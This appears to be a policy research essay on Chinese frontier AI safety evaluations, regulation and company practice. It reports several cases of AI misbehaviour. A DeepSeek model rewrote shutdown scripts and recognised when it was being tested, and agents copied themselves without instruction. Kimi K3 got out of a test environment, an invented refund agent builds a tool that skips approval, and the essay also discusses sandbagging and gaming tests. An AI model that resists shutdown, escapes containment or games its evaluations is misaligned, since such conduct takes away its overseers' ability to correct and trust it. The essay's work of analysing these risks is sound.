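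For Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The results were fairly reassuring:

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
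| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most may be yellow; the tests could not rule it out |
| Collusion between agents | Tested, but not given a zone |

The researchers found that no model reached a red line, but that newer models scored gradually worse on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The newest models they tested came out in the first half of 2025.

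The tests directly address loss of control in the narrow sense. One checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Another checked whether a model would seem to follow its developers' objective during AI research while secretly working towards a different one. TC260 described similar behaviour in Framework 3.0 more than a year later. A sincerely worried research institution would do this kind of work, which takes far more effort than issuing a declaration.

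Some evidence still supports the diplomatic reading. The laboratory published in English during the 2025 World AI Conference, when foreign experts were in Shanghai, and used the British institute's Inspect software for some of its tests. Elmgren and colleagues describe the evaluations as building on global best practices. Borrowing good tools is normal in science, though, and about 80 pages of experiments would be a lot of work just to impress visitors.

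### From measuring the risk to reducing it

Shanghai AI Lab has continued the project, which is better evidence of a real research priority than one well-timed report. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, covers five risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and tested whether models can persuade other models. The update does not cover biological and chemical weapons, although those tests had produced some of the least certain results in 2025.

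The part on uncontrolled AI research now deals mainly with "mis-evolution". An agent can save memories from one task to the next and collect or build new tools. Each addition might help with its work, but together they could lead it to behave in ways its developers never tested. A safety check at release would miss this because the model itself would pass and the problem would develop later.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds learns that customers stop complaining when it pays them at once. It saves that lesson, then writes itself a tool that skips the approval step. Nobody has attacked the agent or retrained the model. (The example is invented, but it shows why memory and tools need testing along with the model.)

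The researchers also proposed and tested ways to reduce these dangers, which goes beyond the monitoring expected under the hedging interpretation. This work also fits the laboratory's commercial interests, since companies want agents that do not learn bad behavior, and Shanghai's science commission and the laboratory had together offered grants in 2025 for models that evolve by themselves.

The laboratory and Concordia issued version 2.0 of the underlying framework in July 2026. Others have started to use it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites it alongside TC260's Framework 3.0.

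### When would an agent copy itself?

A separate study from the laboratory, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), examined whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. AI Safety in China describes two scenarios. In one, a sudden rise in demand strains the agent's system, and a copy would help it monitor the load. In the other, the agent has fewer resources to run on.

The researchers divided self-replication into four steps. The agent has to recognise that its situation calls for action, form an intention to copy itself, make a working copy, and check that the copy has achieved its purpose. These steps distinguish an agent that only considers copying itself from one that can do it. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

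That result sounds worse than the same laboratory's July 2025 report, which put most models in the green zone for self-replication. The two studies used different scenarios and different models, so the higher figure does not mean that models had become more dangerous within a few months. Anyone quoting either figure should explain the test behind it.

The two scenarios don't deserve the same alarm, either. Engineers often start extra copies of a program when demand rises, so an agent that does this without permission may be following good practice in every other respect. An agent that copies itself because its resources are running low looks more like it is protecting itself, although it might also be repeating a familiar story from the human writing it was trained on.

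Of the Chinese work described here, this study is the hardest to explain by motives other than scientific curiosity or concern about loss of control. It does not help a chatbot pass the CAC's content tests, and few customers are likely to ask for it.

### Misuse: hackers, proteins and open models

Chinese researchers have done more work on misuse, at least in the 2025 sample. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to test whether models could carry out realistic cyberattacks. Many earlier tests used one computer with one known flaw, while PACEbench includes networks of several machines, uncertain targets, multi-step attacks and working defences.

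Seven leading models could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past defences such as web firewalls. In late 2025, the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. This was before the Hugging Face break-in and the multi-step attacks in Framework 3.0. Benchmarks are useful for tracking such changes, but reassuring results go out of date quickly.

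In biology, researchers from Peking University, two other Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton used 429 toxins and viral proteins that laboratories had confirmed as dangerous to test models that design proteins. Their attacks got past the models' safeguards in up to 70 per cent of attempts, and the models often reproduced harmful sequences or structures. Making a weapon would also take laboratory work, which the study did not test, so the results do not show that an amateur could make one.

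Researchers at South China University of Technology developed a method meant to stop attackers from removing the safeguards from open models. They taught a model to answer dangerous requests with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to make a bomb. When an attacker retrains the model to give harmful answers, it loses much of its ability to follow any instructions. The method outperformed others on several benchmarks. A developer would still want to know whether determined attackers could restore the lost ability.

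TC260 warned about open models in Framework 2.0 but did not offer much of a remedy, and Chinese academics were evidently working on one at about the same time. But most of the safety community outside China also worries about open models, so the overlap is weak evidence that TC260 influenced the academics' choice of subject.

### Who employs the researchers, and who pays them

All 13 papers in the 2025 sample involve at least one Chinese university or research institute. One also involves Alibaba, and another involves the start-up 01.AI. The state supports much of this research at least indirectly, because it funds most of these institutions. It supports research in many unrelated fields the same way, so this funding alone does not show that frontier safety is a state priority.

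*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks. Twenty of its 21 authors, including Zeng Yi, list the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as an affiliation, and 17 of those 20 also list the brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The institute can assemble a team of researchers, but most of them also seem to belong to another academic institution.

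All but one of the authors also belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means keeping AI aligned when it is much more capable than people. Beijing's science authorities award the Key Laboratory title, so city officials have formally recognized research on a problem that belongs almost entirely to frontier safety. This recognition is better evidence of state support than another paper would be, though a title can come with little money.

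The notes in which authors thank their funders would be a more direct test. Concordia's totals measure publications and not funding, as EconoTimes points out, so the growth in papers could have come from many sources. What an NSFC grant number means depends on the kind of grant:

- If the grant came from a special call on alignment, the paper would be good evidence of official interest.
- If it was a general or young-scientist grant for a safety project, it would show that such work can get public money, but not that anyone in government asked for it.
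- If the grant was for something else, such as image recognition, the researchers had probably put existing money towards a new interest.

MOST's more prescriptive grants would be stronger evidence of state direction. But papers often list several funders, and one on deceptive agents might list a grant for reliable industrial software. Checking only for the funder's name would therefore overstate how much of this research the state directs.

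The known alignment calls are too small to explain the boom. If NSFC's two calls in 2024 led to three alignment projects and each produced ten papers, the total of 30 would be fewer than Chinese researchers published in June 2025 alone. Most of the money must therefore have come from general grants, universities, companies and laboratories' core budgets, unless the government has funded a large programme that outsiders cannot see.

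### Why a scientist might choose the subject anyway

Scientists have good reasons to work on frontier safety without any instruction from the state. International conferences accept far more safety papers than they did in 2023, and doctoral students need publications. New models also give researchers new behaviour to study, often without paying to train a model themselves. A team can test open models on its own computers and pay for access to most of the others.

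In the 2024 report, eight of the 11 key groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked in the top 2 per cent of their field by citations. Researchers with such records could probably get funding for other work, so their choice of safety suggests that they find the problems important, or at least scientifically interesting.

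Papers are therefore better evidence about China's experts than about its officials. The sincere-concern reading covers both groups, and the evidence for the experts is fairly strong. The evidence for officials would be stronger if they used the research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is unusually well placed to turn a published test into a national standard, because its director chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety standards. A standard requiring developers to test agents for self-replication would be a clear sign that officials were using the research, but it is not among the group's priorities for 2026.

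## What developers do and what regulators test

Chinese rules cover what a chatbot may say in far more detail than whether it will stop when told to. For several years most developers did little about frontier risk beyond signing pledges. That began to change in the second half of 2026, when some of the largest companies paid for outside tests, limited their models' hacking skills or delayed the release of weights. No rule seems to have required these measures, and most of them deal with misuse, not loss of control.

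### What a company must pass before release

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, outlines the approval process for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Combined with the CAC standards that Alex Colville examined, it works roughly like this:

1. **Preparation.** The company guards against the 31 risks in those standards and builds its bank of test questions.
2. **Security assessment.** The company must pass a mandatory assessment, which Remler describes as broadly defined. Technical standards turn the general rules into specific tests.
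3. **Registration.** The company gives the CAC documentation for its central registry of public AI products. The authorities can also demand access to training data and to the model's parameters.
4. **Checks after launch.** The company updates its test questions every month and remains subject to the content rules.

Most of this concerns content security. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, AI systems must reflect socialist values and refuse to produce material that "subverts state power". Remler concludes that the whole system is an instrument of political control. His report argues that Chinese AI threatens American security, so he has reason to stress political control. But people close to the regulators gave Alvin Graylin a similar account.

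Content tests can reduce some frontier risks. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is safer than one that complies, whatever the regulator's reason for testing it. But a bank of questions can't show what a model does when it has access to files and encounters evidence that someone is about to shut it down.

| Requirement | Main concern | Would it catch a model that resists shutdown? |
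|---|---|---|
| The 31 risks and the question bank | Content | No |
| Security assessment | Broad, with content first | Only if the assessors chose to test for it |
| Registration and documents | State oversight | No, though officials could ask for more information |
| May 2026 guidelines on agents | Agents' behaviour and network security | Possibly |

The guidelines on agents come closest to a rule on loss of control. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. A regulator would find it hard to enforce a duty to "improve" without specifying what level of ability is sufficient.

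ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. On frontier AI, Zhang explained that Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". A researcher who saw a model deceive its testers would therefore be expected to tell officials, but the company would not have to look for such behaviour.

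*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. Such a law could apply to models still in the laboratory, which the present approval process does not cover.

### What CAICT measured

CAICT, the state think tank, has tested models since April 2024 together with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of Chinese AI companies. In July 2025 it published risk grades for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

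| Grade | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 | 7% |
| Low risk | 3 | 20% |
| Medium risk | 9 | 60% |
| High risk | 2 | 13% |

A state body was willing to put nearly three-quarters of the models it tested in the top two risk grades. But according to ChinAI, these were tests of coding models. The results give some evidence of whether a model is safe to use for programming, but little evidence of whether it would escape human control.

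Another CAICT result shows how its interests differ from those of a frontier safety laboratory. CAICT and the technology company Ant examined the written reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produces before it answers. They found that 6 per cent of the reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". Safety researchers elsewhere often read such reasoning for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

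CAICT also found that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful output three times as often when users tried to manipulate it. That could be a rise from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60. As with most of its results, CAICT did not name the model.

For 2026 CAICT invited companies to register models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests fall into five categories:

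- **Safety inside the model**, including another round for coding models.
- **Development platforms**, including whether companies can trust the tools they use to build large models.
- **Applications**, including AI smartphones.
- **AI used for security work**, including automated tests with agents.
- **Infrastructure**, including a measure of how autonomously AI writes code.

The last of these might reveal how close models are to doing AI research on their own. None of the tests that ChinAI highlights explicitly covers deception or resistance to shutdown, although CAICT had added deception and loss of control to its intended scope that February. Registration is also voluntary, and companies that want a certificate will tend to enter models they expect to pass.

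### The record on pledges

Companies have promised more than the rules require. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks, including the point at which a risk would be too great for them to continue. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are among the companies that signed a similar Chinese pledge in December 2024.

According to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. A reader replied by citing progress reports from DeepSeek and others, but those reports concerned the domestic pledge. A company can describe its safety procedures to a Chinese industry body without publishing the limits it promised in Seoul.

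Developers have also published little safety information. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31 models.

Several Western companies have retreated from their own safety promises, so a broken promise is poor evidence that Chinese developers are unusually indifferent to frontier risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous limits. No company scored above C- for "existential safety", the category that covers catastrophic loss of control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the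 institute's survey, but neither did America's xAI or France's Mistral.

### What companies changed in 2026

Zhipu (Z.ai) was one of the first developers to delay an open release for safety reasons. It introduced GLM-5.3 with scores on two tests of hacking ability, but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at finding and exploiting security flaws. The two-week delay may give defenders time to fix some weaknesses before anyone can download the model.

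Other companies followed in the autumn:

| Company | What it did | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Released GLM-5.3's weights in stages after security reviews | Cyberattacks |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks |
| Tencent | Limited Hy4's training data on cybersecurity and published outside tests | Cyberattacks, harmful biology and other frontier risks |
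| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship model and kept a stronger version closed | Misuse, though profit may explain the closed version |
| ByteDance | Set up a new safety department | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Paid for an outside assessment of V4 Pro | Misuse and loss of control |

Moonshot had reason to be cautious because in August its earlier model, Kimi K3, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Reducing a model's hacking skills could make both criminals and a runaway model less dangerous, since a model needs some of those skills to break out of a sealed environment.

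Tencent also gave up some capability. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company restricted what Hy4 learned about cybersecurity to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. At the launch on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and safety documents within days. The resulting document was 81 pages long, and Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks.

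ByteDance's safety department is harder to judge. Concordia AI reported its creation in October, but a safety department at the company behind TikTok could work on anything from banned content to deceptive agents. The number of people it assigns to frontier risk would be better evidence of its priorities than its name.

### DeepSeek's model rewrites the shutdown script

DeepSeek had reportedly tested its own models for frontier risks without publishing the results. In November 2026, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gave outsiders a much better look. It covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia designed the tests and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

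In all five areas the model was less capable of causing harm than the strongest closed and open models. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act in secret over long periods.

The shutdown tests were less reassuring. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Two months earlier, TC260 had listed the same behaviour in Framework 3.0 without naming any models.

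Concordia warns that the model often recognised when it was being tested, including on a standard test of resistance to shutdown. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual or act out the behaviour the test seems to call for, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 40 per cent. The model also tended to look for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though Concordia found few exact shortcuts.

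The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers kept adapting their prompts to get past its safeguards. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Publishing such results is a somewhat credible signal, because DeepSeek risked embarrassment that it could have avoided by not commissioning the assessment. However, it risked less if the version dates from 13 August, as the model's name suggests, because the assessment came out on 26 November, too late to affect the original release.

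DeepSeek may also have had commercial reasons. European Union law uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Concordia mentions that it took part in a European AI Office workshop on outside evaluators. Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Graylin and colleagues. A company that wanted European customers would have good reason to pay for this kind of report even if it never worried about losing control of a model.

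### A running measure of risk

Concordia also tracks many models over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers 15 Chinese and foreign developers and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, Concordia combines a model's scores for capability and safe behavior into a "risk index".

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. These figures track the riskiest model in each area, not the average model. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were consistently low-risk. In some areas, including cyberattacks, the index for DeepSeek and Qwen models rose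 early and then fell.

In the report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Standing still is a problem when models are becoming more capable. A simplified index with invented numbers, which multiplies ability by the rate of unsafe behaviour, shows why:

| Model | Ability | Unsafe behaviour | Risk |
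|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| This year's, no safer | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| This year's, twice as safe | 80 | 10% | 8 |

The split between misuse and loss of control makes sense if companies respond mainly to rules and customers. A bank that buys a chatbot wants it to refuse to help criminals, and the CAC wants it to refuse banned requests. Few customers ask whether a model would tamper with a shutdown script. But the platform also covers foreign developers, so the finding does not show that Chinese companies neglect loss of control more than foreign ones do.

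Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. Its August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

An index can jump like that without an equally large jump in ability. If it counted only ability above 50, for example, a model that improved from 55 to 65 would triple its score from 5 to 15, although its ability would have risen by less than a fifth. The new version also makes comparisons with earlier reports harder, because changes in the tests or scoring may account for part of the rise. Crossing the threshold still matters if Concordia set it at the point where a model becomes useful for causing serious harm.

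Concordia now has a customer among the developers it rates. Fixed fees and a ban on vetoes reduce the conflict of interest, but an organisation that hopes for more commissions may still be reluctant to offend its customers. However, Concordia did publish the shutdown result.

### Do laboratories treat safety as compliance?

Graylin's notes from Shanghai in July 2026 are the most direct testimony against the idea that developers see frontier risk as a research priority. He reports that leading laboratories treated safety as compliance, paid little attention to loss of control, and already found the government's rules a burden. Attention to biological, chemical and nuclear misuse was also fairly limited.

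Graylin does not name the contacts or say how many there were. "Laboratories" could mean the heads of five companies or a few engineers, and it is unclear whether the contacts included anyone from a safety team. Paul Triolo attended the same conference and formed a more favourable view, mostly of the safety institutes.

Still, these people had little to gain by saying it. Xi had just called at the conference for AI to stay under human control, so a developer who wanted to make a good impression would have claimed to be working hard on the problem. The account also matches the approval process, which requires companies to do a lot of work on content and very little on loss of control.

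Developers' expectations about future AI may be part of the explanation. Graylin found that they define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI only to match human workers will worry about mistakes and misuse before worrying about AI that nobody can stop.

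Some leaders talk about more dramatic possibilities. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that such systems would need international cooperation to keep the world safe. Tang's remark and most of the companies' new measures came after Graylin's visit, so the July account may already be somewhat dated. But those measures mostly concern hackers, apart from DeepSeek's assessment and perhaps Tencent's.

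### Is a shortage of chips to blame?

Several developers told Graylin that American chip controls make their models less safe, because labs short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. They argued that if the US government cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power.

Almost every AI researcher whom Lawfare's contributors met in China complained about the shortage of computing power, but the shortage does not show that companies have to give up safety tests. A laboratory that spent 1 per cent of its computing power on such tests could lose half its chips and still run every test by raising that share to 2 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, and thorough testing of agents can take more computing power. Content tests continue despite the shortage because companies can't launch without them.

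Some of what is missing requires almost no computing power, such as publishing results a company already has or saying at what point it would stop a release. Outsiders can also do some of the testing. Concordia assessed DeepSeek's model through the kind of online access that customers use, and Shanghai AI Lab has tested other developers' models.

Developers who say that more chips would make AI safer may be right, but they would ask for the chips anyway. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists. The developers' argument would be much easier to believe if they promised to use a fixed share of new computing power for frontier tests and let outsiders check.

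### Would a worried state allow open weights?

China lets companies give away some of the world's most capable models, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about six months behind the American frontier, according to a joint American and British evaluation that Lawfare cites. A sceptic could reasonably ask why a government that feared losing control of AI would allow this.

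In the DeepSeek assessment, guardrails made the model much less likely to rewrite shutdown scripts, but people who run the weights on their own computers can leave the guardrails out. Thorbecke also reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open models and found the basic building blocks of loss of control in them.

One Chinese argument, made in Meng Fanzhe's *People's Daily* article, is that open models strengthen security because defenders can use and adapt them. This is a good reply to worries about hackers, since defenders get the same models as attackers, but it works less well for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from Tsinghua's security studies centre, examines how far open models can count as global public goods.

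Other Chinese experts would keep openness but add safeguards, such as the assessment centre that Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe proposed. Liao and Zhang think regulation is not yet urgent, which is consistent with real concern, because someone can fear future models and still think today's are too weak to escape for long. Concordia found that DeepSeek's model has limited ability to copy itself, which supports their view for now.

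Officials seem to be moving towards a similar compromise. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to let companies release basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. They also explain that an outright ban would hurt China, because open models help make up for the shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi endorsed both openness and control in his July speech, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

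A review might have a purpose other than preventing loss of control. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials met AI companies in July to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones. Such restrictions would not prevent a model from escaping control inside China. The same discussions covered the theft of Chinese AI technology, which suggests that officials wanted, at least in part, to keep valuable know-how at home.

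That month, laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to close their models. He suggests that the leaders had not yet heard about the plans, that officials disagreed, or that the restrictions would be narrow. The third explanation looks best so far. When new export controls appeared in October, Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight".

Officials' permission for open releases is therefore only moderate evidence that they are not sincerely concerned. It suggests they consider the present danger smaller than the economic and diplomatic benefits, which is also how CAICT ranked loss of control in 2025. The evidence will get stronger as models improve. If officials let a company publish a model that could reliably copy itself and resist shutdown, they could no longer say the danger was remote.
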